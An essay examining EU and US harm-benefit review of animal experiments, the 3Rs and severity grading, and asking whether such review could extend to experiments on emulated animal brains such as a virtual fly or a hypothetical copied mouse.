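# Harm-benefit review of animal experiments as a model for experiments on emulated minds

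## What harm-benefit review is, and what an experiment on an emulation would be

Harm-benefit analysis is the judgement of whether the expected benefit of an experiment justifies the harm its subjects are likely to suffer. In the European Union, a public authority must make that judgement before anyone may start an experiment on live mice, fish or monkeys. In the United States, each research institution appoints a committee to review its own animal work, and the legal basis for requiring it to weigh harm against benefit is weaker. Both systems were created to protect living animals, but neuroscientists have begun to copy the brains of small animals into software. None of the copies made so far comes close to a complete animal. If a better one could feel pain or fear, experiments on it would raise the same question of whether the benefit justifies the harm.

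### From the 3Rs to the Directive

In 1959 the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which asked experimenters to pursue replacement, reduction and refinement, now known as the 3Rs. The standard American handbook, the National Academies' *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, defines replacement as the use of methods that avoid using animals. Replacement can be absolute, as when a computer program takes the animal's place, or relative, as when a fly takes the place of a mouse. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals, or more information from the same number, without adding to their pain. Refinement means changing the housing or the procedure so that the animals suffer less. Under these definitions an emulated mouse would count as a replacement, because it is a program that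 spares a living animal, and the definitions don't cover the possibility that the program is itself a subject.

The 3Rs govern how an experimenter works, so a study can use the fewest possible mice, with the best pain relief the design allows, and still hurt them for a result that nobody needs. Lawmakers began to deal with that gap in the 1980s. In 1985 the United States Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act to require research facilities to set up committees to oversee their animal work, and a second statute that year required committees at institutions funded by the Public Health Service. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986 went further by requiring the minister to weigh the likely adverse effects on the animals against the likely benefit before granting a project licence.

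The European Communities adopted their first directive on laboratory animals on 24 November 1986. The European Union later replaced it with *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) ("the Directive"). According to the Directive's recitals, the numbered reasons at the head of the text, some member states had gone on to protect laboratory animals well after the first directive, while others had applied only the minimum. The recitals treat these differences as a barrier to trade as well as a welfare problem, so the Directive is meant to address both. Its final goal is to replace live animals fully as soon as science permits. Until then, recital 39 calls for weighing the likely harm to the animal against the expected benefits of the project, in an impartial evaluation independent of the people who will run the study.

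### One application in Europe

Suppose a university laboratory wants to test a drug to treat pathological fear. The researchers will play mice a tone, follow it with an electric shock to the feet, and repeat this until the animals freeze at the tone alone. Half the mice will then get the drug, and the researchers will measure whether those mice freeze less than the others.

The university, or the person responsible for the project, sends an application to the competent authority, the public body the member state has chosen to evaluate and authorise projects. Under Article 37 of the Directive, the application contains the project proposal, a summary for non-specialists, and the details listed in Annex VI, including the species and number of animals, the pain relief, and the point at which the experimenters would end an animal's suffering early. The authority acknowledges the application and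 states how long it will take to decide. If something is missing, it must tell the applicant as quickly as possible.

Every project must then pass a full review, called the project evaluation. The authority must confirm that the project has a scientific, educational or legal justification, that its purposes justify the use of animals, and that its design is as humane and environmentally sensitive as possible. Article 38 gives the authority six tasks. It evaluates the objectives and predicted benefits, checks the plan against the 3Rs, and gives each procedure a severity classification, which grades the expected suffering. It also carries out the harm-benefit analysis, examines any special justification the plan needs, such as for using primates or endangered species, and decides whether and when the project should be assessed again after it ends.

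Article 38(2)(d) requires a harm-benefit analysis. The authority must assess whether the expected outcome, which may benefit human beings, animals or the environment, justifies the animals' suffering, pain and distress, taking ethical considerations into account. For the fear study, this means weighing repeated shocks and induced fear against a drug that might, some years later, help people with anxiety disorders. The article requires the authority to reach a judgement but doesn't specify how to compare the harm with the benefit.

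The authority must complete all this within 40 working days of receiving a complete application. If the project is complex or multi-disciplinary, it may extend the period once, by up to 15 working days, and must give its reasons. The authority should draw on expertise in the relevant science, experimental design and statistics, veterinary practice, and animal care, and it may consider the opinions of independent parties.

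If the application succeeds, the laboratory receives an authorisation for at most five years. The authorisation names the people responsible and covers only the procedures that the authority evaluated, at the severity it assigned. If the researchers later want to use a stronger shock, they need an amendment and a further favourable evaluation, which Article 44 requires for any change that may make things worse for the animals. The authority can withdraw the authorisation if the laboratory departs from the plan. Within six months of authorisation, the state submits the summary, without names, for publication in a database that the European Commission maintains. If the authority had graded any of the procedures as severe, it would have to carry out a retrospective assessment, an official check of what the project achieved and what harm it caused.

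### The same study in the United States

An American laboratory with the same plan would submit a protocol to its own university's Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC). The members discuss the protocol at a meeting, or leave it to designated reviewers if no member asks for a full discussion. The committee approves it, requires changes or withholds approval, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal. No national body licenses individual experiments, but federal inspectors and funding agencies oversee the institution and its committee. The National Academies describe this arrangement as self-regulation together with regulatory oversight.

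The committee also asks different questions. The regulations under the Animal Welfare Act require the researcher to consider alternatives to painful procedures, minimize pain and distress, and assure the committee that the experiment does not needlessly repeat earlier work. They contain no counterpart to Article 38(2)(d), and they generally bar the committee from prescribing how researchers design or conduct experiments.

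The duty to weigh harms against benefits comes mainly from the *Guide*, which the Public Health Service requires the institutions it funds to use as the basis of their animal programmes. Its chapter on committee review tells IACUCs to weigh a study's objectives against animal welfare concerns when a protocol needs special consideration, for instance because it involves pain that the researchers cannot relieve. The opening chapter justifies this by describing the use of animals as a privilege that society grants researchers in the expectation of significant new knowledge or some improvement in human or animal well-being. But the *Guide* leaves professionals a good deal of discretion. It defines "must" as a duty and "should" as a strong recommendation that individual circumstances can override.

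So a European authority that approved the fear study without a harm-benefit analysis would have skipped a step the law requires. An American committee could complete every check in the Animal Welfare Act regulations without having to decide whether the drug justified the shocks. This legal difference does not show whether the European step produces better decisions in practice.

### What a brain emulation is

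A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its function. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, while an emulation must do so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or say that there was none.

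The distinction matters for harm because one reason to think a copied brain might feel something is that it does internally what the original does. But Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics out of their survey, so calling a model an "emulation" in their sense does not settle whether it is sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Nor does it guarantee that the model is accurate. The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets as a minimum an accurate map of the connections between nearly all the neurons, several cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and timing fine enough for individual spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send). Researchers then have to measure how well such a model matches the living brain.

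To build an emulation, researchers first record neural activity while the animal is alive. After it dies, they preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace every neuron through them to produce a wiring map, or connectome. They then build a model from the map and use the recordings to set its parameters and test it. The survey describes how far each step had progressed by late 2025.

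| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | roughly half the nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | tens of thousands |
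| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | about one million, in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre | very small samples, in clinical settings |

Models of the worm now reproduce some basic behaviours in a virtual body, and models of the fly's brain predict how certain circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Models of the mouse and human brains are still only proofs of concept. Models of all these species still largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. This limits their use for studying fear or mood, which depend heavily on neuromodulation.

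### The fly of March 2026

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into the computational model behind most of the recent excitement. Each neuron in the model gathers input, fires when it reaches a threshold, and resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map, but the modellers had to assume the thresholds and time constants. They used the same values for every neuron, since nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the modellers switch on the sugar-sensing cells, activity spreads until it reaches the neuron that extends the proboscis, as it would in a hungry fly. Tests in living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

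In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined this model to a virtual body. On 7 March it announced the first "multi-behaviour" brain upload, and the next day it said it had uploaded a fruit fly. In the video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account published on 10 March, describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar or dust on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons in the model, which computes the resulting neural activity. A small number of output neurons then control the body, two of them for steering, one for forward speed, and others for grooming and feeding. As the body moves, its surroundings change, and new sensory input goes back into the brain model.

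The account describes several limits. Controllers trained to imitate the walking of real flies move the legs, and the team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body. Activity in the visual system has so little influence on behaviour that the company calls it somewhat "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued that these limits defeat the claim. A body already programmed to walk will turn almost any signal into walking, so even a random generator in place of the brain could look like a fly. The connectome in the demonstration acts as a switch for ready-made routines. In the foundation's view, validating an emulation requires checking that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including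 when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

An experiment published in August supports them. Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body in *The digital sphinx*. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the hybrid walked very much like a fly, though the combination has no biological basis. Reviewers at the journal eLife judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy, and a program that flinches convincingly need not contain anything resembling a mouse's fear. Carboncopies has the stronger argument about the word "upload", and Eon concedes most of it in its own list of omissions.

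After the release of a new connectome that includes the fly's nerve cord, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing computer games, and one Reddit user worried that the virtual fly was being tortured. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) answered that no one has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber one was overtrained on a single track. These findings are a strong reason to deny that anyone has uploaded a fly, but a weaker reason to deny that a model could feel anything, because the loop from sensation to movement concerns behaviour.

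Later news about "digital twins" mostly concerns simulation rather than emulation. Stanford University announced in November 2026 that it will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A month later, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* that Exin, a San Francisco start-up, had let an AI agent show pictures and play sounds to one live mouse for three nights while it built a model to predict the animal's responses. No peer-reviewed paper backs the result. The models in both projects learn to predict activity from recordings, and neither copies a brain's wiring.

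Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026. The survey's figures make that hard to believe. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers 0.2 per cent of the brain, and the projects under way in 2025 aimed to map 2 or 3 per cent.

### What the experiments would be for

The earliest experiments on an emulated mouse would probably test whether it is a good copy. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria, and they want tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. If such a test is to cover fear, researchers have to frighten the emulation and compare it with a frightened mouse. Any harm would therefore begin before the emulation had served any further purpose and before anyone knew how faithful it was.

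Drug research is another use. The survey mentions clinicians who hope to test neurological and psychiatric treatments without the time and cost of trials in living bodies. That would require models with realistic receptors and chemical signals. Software also allows interventions that have no close equivalent in an animal. A researcher could strengthen or weaken any chosen set of connections, look for a change that lifts mood or improves memory, and restore the saved original whenever an attempt failed.

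Some people expect much more than better medicine. One motive the survey lists is the hope that AI systems modelled on the human brain might be easier to align with human values. Anyone who believes that badly aligned AI could kill everyone will judge the potential benefit to be enormous, even if a single experiment contributes very little. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than the developers of an ordinary drug could promise. Copying also increases the potential harm, because a program that can suffer can do so in ten thousand copies at once, for little more than the price of the computing.

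An invented case will help test each part of the review. Some years from now, a laboratory has an emulation of one adult mouse, with a virtual body and a virtual cage, that has passed demanding tests of fidelity. The researchers want to weaken certain connections in the amygdala, a region central to fear learning, so that frightening memories fade sooner. They start 10,000 copies from a single saved state. Half receive versions of the edit that differ slightly in strength and location, and the other half run unaltered for comparison. The researchers teach every copy to fear a tone by pairing it with simulated shocks to the feet. Over the next two simulated days, they play the tone again and record how long each copy freezes. Then they stop the runs and delete them. They expect most versions of the edit to do little and some to work. A few will probably leave the copy with a fear that does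 not subside.

The laboratory defends the experiment on two grounds. Like the laboratory with the live mice, it hopes to find a treatment for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Its backers add that learning to edit fear in a mouse is a step towards editing emulated human minds, and that such minds may one day help to keep advanced AI under control. They think there is a one-in-a-million chance that this experiment will decide whether AI is kept under control, and that this chance is enough to justify it.

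## Which subjects are protected

Harm-benefit review first requires a decision about whether the experiment has a subject whose suffering counts. Legislators mostly make this decision in advance by listing kinds of animal. The fear study went through European review because mice are on the list. A laboratory that gave the same shocks to fruit flies would not have needed to apply. The lists differ between countries, and legislators have lengthened some of them as evidence about pain has accumulated, but none includes software.

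### Where the law draws its lines

Article 1 of the Directive covers all live vertebrates except humans, and live cephalopods, such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. It covers larvae once they feed independently, and mammalian foetuses from the last third of their development. Protection starts earlier if the experimenters will let the animal live past that stage and their procedures are likely to make it suffer later. In the recitals, the European Union justifies including cephalopods by citing scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress, and gives a similar reason for late foetuses. Recital 12 adds that people should always treat animals as sentient creatures. An applicant who wants to use mice therefore does not have to show that mice feel pain, and the authority does not reconsider the question for each project.

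The American Animal Welfare Act is narrower, covering only warm-blooded animals. It excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research, although rats and mice are the mammals that laboratories use most (Sims and Sebo, 2025, *Ethical Oversight for Insect Research*). An American committee would probably still review the fear study, because the Public Health Service's policy covers every vertebrate in research that the service funds, and a nonprofit, AAALAC International, accredits more than a thousand organisations worldwide that volunteer to follow the *Guide*. A company that paid for the study itself and sought no accreditation could shock purpose-bred mice without falling under any of these rules.

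| Subject | EU Directive | US Animal Welfare Act | US Public Health Service policy (funded research only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bred for research | covered | not covered | covered |
| Zebrafish larva | covered once it feeds independently | not covered | covered once it hatches |
| Octopus | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Crab | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Adult fruit fly | not covered | not covered | not covered |
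| Emulation of any of these | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Zebrafish larvae show how much protection depends on convention. European reporting rules count zebrafish from five days after fertilisation, when larvae in good conditions start to feed for themselves. American guidance counts them from hatching, at about three days. A laboratory that finishes its tests on day four may therefore need a committee's approval in the United States but no authorisation in Europe. The larvae that matter for emulation are just old enough to count under the European rules, since Zanichelli and colleagues survey work on fish five to seven days old.

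### How evidence moves the lines

The European Commission's 2008 proposal for the Directive covered cephalopods and decapods, the crustaceans that include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The final text protects cephalopods but not decapods. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and four colleagues reviewed the evidence of sentience in both groups for the British government. Their review informed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, as *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) recounts. The Act recognises vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods as sentient, and it set up a committee to examine whether ministers take their welfare into account when making policy. It did not extend the licensing of experiments to crabs, so researchers can still experiment on them without a licence.

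Birch and his colleagues used eight criteria to judge the evidence. Four concern the nervous system: the animal has nociceptors (receptors that respond to damaging stimuli), its brain has regions that combine information from several senses, pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions, and painkillers, or the body's own equivalents, change how the animal responds to injury. The other four concern behaviour: the animal weighs the threat of harm against other things it wants, protects an injured part of its body flexibly, learns to associate a harmful event with a neutral one, and seeks out painkillers when hurt.

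No single criterion is decisive. The reviewers ask how many of the eight criteria a group of animals meets and how good the evidence is for each. They treat a missing study as a gap in knowledge.

The behavioural criteria have attracted the most doubt. Hermit crabs, for instance, weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon, and Birch takes this as a sign that the crab represents the value of what it might lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position on the board, and that people constantly make trade-offs to keep their balance while walking, without being aware of them. This reply works against any single criterion but is weaker against the whole list, because an animal that meets most of the eight criteria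 has far more in common with a mammal in pain than a chess program does.

Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the same list to insects in 2022. According to Sims and Sebo, adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight criteria, while fly larvae, bees, wasps and ants met four. Gibbons and colleagues found no strong evidence that any insect fails a criterion. But hardly anyone has tested whether injured insects prefer an anaesthetic, and most reports of insects tending their wounds are anecdotes from studies of other topics.

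Sims and Sebo argue that insect research, which uses billions of insects a year, should undergo ethical review because there is a realistic chance that insects are sentient, and a realistic chance is enough to oblige people to consider an animal's welfare when their decisions affect it. Nearly 500 experts have signed the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which makes both claims about consciousness in insects and many other animals. Sebo was one of its lead organisers. He and Sims accept that review takes time and that committees will sometimes approve the wrong studies or block the right ones. They think these drawbacks should affect how people review insect experiments, perhaps with lighter procedures than those for mice, but do not justify having no review.

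That seems right but incomplete. A government that relied on these criteria to recognise crabs has no principled reason to ignore them for flies, though the sheer number of flies gives it a practical one.

### An emulation under present law

An emulated mouse is not a live vertebrate, so neither the Directive nor the American rules apply to it. Under Recital 39, project evaluation should deal with new experimental techniques as they emerge, but this refers to techniques that experimenters apply to live animals.

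In Europe, the law covers the mouse whose brain the laboratory copies, because recording from a living brain through surgery is a procedure that needs authorisation. The applicants could list the emulation among the benefits, since it might later replace live animals. Once the original mouse is dead and the model works, the laboratory can start 10,000 copies and teach them all to fear a tone without anyone's approval. The philosopher John Basl observed in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness, unlike research on animals, has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes him and adds that it may be even harder to find out whether an emulated cat or dog is conscious than whether an emulated human is.

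The gap will probably matter first for small animals. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and one such project would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Worms, flies and zebrafish larvae all have brains that small. A mouse brain has 10,000 times the volume of a fly's and would be far harder to emulate. So the first good emulation may well be of an animal that the law does not protect even when it is alive.

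The eight criteria transfer badly to emulations, though legislators who wanted to close the gap might turn to them because they have already helped extend legal protection to crabs. Sims and Sebo give most weight to behaviour when judging insects, because insect brains differ so much from ours and different kinds of brain might support the same feelings. But behaviour is poor evidence of feelings in emulations, because a trained controller can easily produce lifelike movement, as *The digital sphinx* showed with worm wiring that walked like a fly.

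The anatomical criteria have the opposite defect, because an accurate copy meets them automatically. If the mouse had pathways from its nociceptors to its cortex, the map has them too. The painkiller test would be the most informative at present, because existing models leave out most of the chemistry that painkillers act on and would fail it. If a later emulation met all eight criteria, that would show that the copy is faithful, but people who doubt that a program can feel anything would still doubt that this one does.

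### Treating the copy like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for acting without resolving that doubt. Under this principle, people should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. His example, reported in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

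An emulation shares its causal structure with the original brain, so if that structure produces the mouse's fear, it should produce fear in the copy too. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg acknowledges that the feasibility of emulation depends on contested philosophical views, including functionalism, the view that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in the system, whatever it is made of, and the view that minds do not require living tissue. The rule is only to assume that the copy *could* have the same mental properties, so someone who thinks functionalism is probably false can still follow it as a precaution.

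In Europe, the laboratory with 10,000 copies of the emulated mouse would face the same evaluation as a laboratory with 10,000 live mice. In the United States, the rule would also carry over the exemptions, so under the Animal Welfare Act the copies would have as little protection as the purpose-bred mouse they came from.

Sandberg's rule changes nothing for the emulated fly, because the law doesn't protect living flies. The rule would protect a faithful copy of a six-day-old zebrafish larva, because the Directive already protects the original. A fish is therefore likely to be the first emulated animal for which the rule would make a legal difference.

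The rule is harder to apply to inaccurate emulations. Eon's emulated fly leaves out so much that the analogy with a living fly is weak. An authority could restrict the rule to emulations that have passed tests of fidelity, but the rule would then not cover the tests themselves, which may already involve frightening the emulation.

An inaccurate emulation could still suffer. A model that included the pathways for pain but left out the chemistry that damps it might suffer more than any mouse, or it might feel nothing, and comparing it with the original cannot show which. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* quotes a similar warning that the first conscious machines might resemble infants with severe cognitive deficits and would have no representative on any ethics committee. Sandberg's rule gives less guidance about the many inaccurate emulations that researchers will make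 before they make good ones.

### Whether feeling needs a living body

Some philosophers think that no emulation, however accurate, could be a subject. Gary Comstock, who has written on the moral standing of animals, argues for a view of this kind in *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, using Anthropic's chatbot Claude as his example. He lists five capacities of simple minds such as those of dogs and pigs: a unified perspective, a limited span of memory and anticipation, concepts, causal reasoning, and the ability to feel. He accepts that Claude has all of these except the ability to feel. Comstock believes that pain requires organic material because feelings, as far as anyone knows, depend on hormones, signals from inside the body and other features of living systems.

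Comstock considers the objection that eyes have evolved many times, in unrelated lineages and from different materials, so perhaps feeling can also arise in more than one way. He answers that eyes and feelings do different jobs. An eye extracts information about the outside world, which many mechanisms can do. Pain and hunger register damage to an animal's body or a shortage of food, and an animal that ignores them for long will die. Claude has no body to keep alive, so in Comstock's view its pain or hunger would not be about anything.

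Comstock's argument excludes Claude more easily than it excludes an emulated mouse. He requires both a body with something at stake and organic chemistry, and a detailed emulation might meet the first requirement. Suppose the laboratory models the virtual mouse's blood sugar, temperature and stress hormones, and the animal dies in the simulation if its brain fails to keep them in range. Its hunger would then be about something it needs to survive. Comstock could answer that a simulated body is not at risk in the way a real one is, since the computer will be fine whatever happens to the mouse. But his case would then depend mostly on the requirement for organic material, which he offers as a considered hunch, not a proof. Eon's fly fails the first requirement as well, because it largely lacks hunger and hormones.

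Comstock is not alone. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation, according to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*. Eric Mandelbaum, in a 2022 paper that Chomanski discusses, raises the possibility that consciousness depends on the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a copy at the level of whole neurons would leave out something consciousness requires. An emulation at a finer scale could still be conscious, provided that the specific neural hardware is not essential too.

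*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, an online essay, argues that emulations would clearly have moral status and that the features that give them this status are computational. A paper on insects, *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018), suggests that an accurate emulation of an insect may well be conscious, and recommends using insects to work out ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human. The recommendation is sensible, but the paper supports its claim about consciousness with integrated information theory, which counts against that claim. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, the theory's leading proponents, hold that consciousness depends on the machine's physical causal structure, so an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost no consciousness.

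This dispute is unsettled, and an authority could not wait for it to be resolved. Comstock's argument is a good reason to think it less likely that an emulated mouse feels pain. But the argument ends in a hunch, so it cannot show that the chance is negligible, as it would have to do to justify leaving the mouse out of review.

### Birch's precaution, and where it leads

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if it meets two conditions, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong set out. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions against them. Birch avoids putting a number on how probable sentience must be. He considers anyone whose decisions create a risk of suffering for a candidate reckless or negligent if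 they do not consider which precautions would be proportionate. He wants informed and inclusive democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels, to judge what is proportionate. He calls systems that fall short of candidacy but deserve more research "investigation priorities".

His candidates include all adult vertebrates, all adult insects, octopuses and their relatives, and most decapods. Insect larvae and nematode worms are investigation priorities. He also includes AI systems with the features that some computational theories treat as the basis of consciousness, such as a global workspace, in which one part of a system broadcasts information to all the others.

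An emulated mouse that had passed demanding tests would be a strong candidate for protection. Its brain would have whatever computational features the mouse's brain has. It would also meet the second condition more easily than most AI systems, because people know much about what frightens and hurts a mouse, and the researchers could inspect every neuron in the copy.

Birch's approach and Sandberg's rule could treat an emulated fly differently. Birch counts living adult flies as sentience candidates on scientific grounds, regardless of their legal status, chiefly because of the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. A complete and accurate copy would reproduce that region's activity, so his approach could protect an emulated fly even while living flies had no legal protection. Eon's model includes the region's wiring, but its neurons are uniform and it has hardly any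 chemical signalling, so it seems to be an investigation priority at most.

Birch leaves maggots out because their central complex is not fully developed, though fly larvae met as many of the eight criteria as bees did. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that more popular theories tie consciousness to connections across the brain rather than to a particular region. Birch agrees that another panel of experts could reasonably decide differently.

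*When Should We Protect AI?* reports Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's (2023) argument that a chance of sentience of around one in a thousand is enough for moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. The invented experiment would pass that threshold on quite sceptical assumptions. Its 10,000 copies start from the same saved state and run on the same kind of machine, so either almost all of them feel something or none does. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience, the laboratory would therefore be taking a small risk of a very large harm, and the expected number of ten sentient mice is misleading.

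Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong worry about where such reasoning leads. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, insects together count for more than a thousand times as much as humanity. Even if insects are only 10 per cent likely to have that much sentience, a panel with seats allocated in proportion would have about a hundred representatives of insects for each one of humans. Birch avoids such conclusions by leaving proportionality to panels of human citizens, who would surely favour humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find nothing in his principles to justify this favouritism. They do not claim that humans should give way to insects, since a reader may either accept that conclusion or find it absurd and reject the principles.

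Emulation makes this worry more pressing, because copies are easier to produce than insects. On the same figures, ten million copies of an emulated fly would count for as much as one person, and a company with enough computers could start them all in an afternoon.

The backers in the invented case would also question the claim that caution favours the possible victim. Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do terrible harm, while wrongly attributing it usually does less. The backers would reply that if the experiment could help to keep advanced AI under control, delaying it for the sake of mice that feel nothing might also do great harm.

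These are stronger objections to giving emulated animals a fixed weight than to reviewing experiments on them. An authority that agrees to look at the 10,000 copies has committed itself only to reading an application and asking for precautions, and at that stage it need not decide how many copies are worth one patient. Such a review would take little work for a single mouse experiment, but it only postpones the problem of numbers. Once reviewers give each copy some weight, however small, and simply add the weights up, the harm in a large enough run will outweigh almost any benefit.

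### Brain tissue in a dish

Regulators already face a similar problem with neural organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Researchers can join organoids that represent different brain regions into "assembloids", and can transplant them into animals. Unlike an emulated mouse, which has a virtual body but no living cells, an organoid has the living cells and chemistry that Comstock asks for but no body to look after. Birch would count an organoid as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent.

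Specialists met at Asilomar in California from 10 to 12 November 2025 to discuss who should oversee research on human neural organoids and assembloids. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) argues that existing oversight falls short. Its core ethical questions include the welfare of animals that receive transplants and what donors should know about how researchers might use their cells. An animal committee can consider the host animal, and research ethics rules can require the donor's consent, but these protections don't cover an organoid that stays in its dish, because it is neither host nor donor.

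In emulation research, also, an authority can protect the mouse during the recordings, and a person can consent or refuse before anyone copies their brain, but neither step protects the copy. If regulators find a way to review organoid experiments for the organoids' sake, they will have a model for emulations that does not depend on classifying the subject as an animal.

The report also cites an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The next year, the National Institutes of Health strengthened the agreement by issuing guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. Similar funding conditions could bind a university that wanted to emulate 10,000 frightened mice on a public grant, but they would not bind a start-up that paid for its own computers.

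## How suffering is graded

Once an authority knows that an experiment will use protected animals, it has to estimate how much they are likely to suffer. It places each procedure in one of four classes. Classifying a procedure as severe triggers the retrospective assessment, and the Directive in principle forbids severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve.

### From a procedure to a class

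Annex VIII of the Directive defines the classes by what an individual animal will probably experience.

| Class | Expected experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | none after the anaesthetic, because the animal never wakes | an operation under general anaesthesia that ends with the animal's death |
| Mild | mild pain or distress for a short time, or no significant effect on well-being | an MRI scan under sedation |
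| Moderate | moderate pain or distress for a short time, or mild pain or distress for a long time | opening the skull under anaesthesia, with pain relief afterwards |
| Severe | severe pain or distress, or moderate pain or distress for a long time | forcing an animal to swim until it is exhausted |

A reviewer looks for the closest match in the Annex's list of examples, and three of them could fit the fear study. A procedure is mild if it causes slight, brief pain that the animal can avoid, and moderate if the animal cannot escape and is moderately distressed. Inescapable electric shock is severe, for instance when researchers use it to produce learned helplessness, a state in which an animal stops trying to get away. The mice in the fear study cannot avoid the shocks, so the grade depends on how strong the current is, how many shocks each mouse receives and how long the fear lasts. A few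 weak shocks would probably make the study moderate, and hundreds of strong ones would make it severe.

Other examples in the Annex show how circumstances change a grade. Keeping an animal for less than a day in a metabolic cage, a small cage that collects its urine and droppings, is mild. Up to five days with moderate restriction of movement is moderate, and a prolonged stay with severe restriction is severe. Housing a sociable rat alone for a short time is mild, while long and complete isolation of a dog or a monkey is severe. Opening an animal's chest is moderate with proper painkillers and severe without them. The reviewer also considers the animal's species, age, genetic make-up and training, and whether the experimenters will end its suffering early. According to guidance from the European Commission, stopping at a well-chosen point can move a severe procedure into a lower class.

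Repetition is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Working document on a severity assessment framework* (2012) states that there is no direct link between how often experimenters do something and how severe it is. A monkey may get used to a mild procedure, or it may come to dread a stressful one. Under the framework, several mild procedures do not automatically count as a moderate one, but their effects can accumulate. Brønstad, Newcomer and colleagues note in *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments* (2016) that moderate procedures can have a severe effect if experimenters repeat them over a long period or crowd them into a short one. Reviewers therefore have to judge the animal's experience as a whole.

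The grade depends on the worst effects that an individual animal is likely to suffer after the experimenters have taken every appropriate step to reduce them. The number of animals does not affect the grade, so an experiment that shocks 4,000 mice gets the same grade as one that shocks 40. The authority has to account for the difference elsewhere in the project evaluation.

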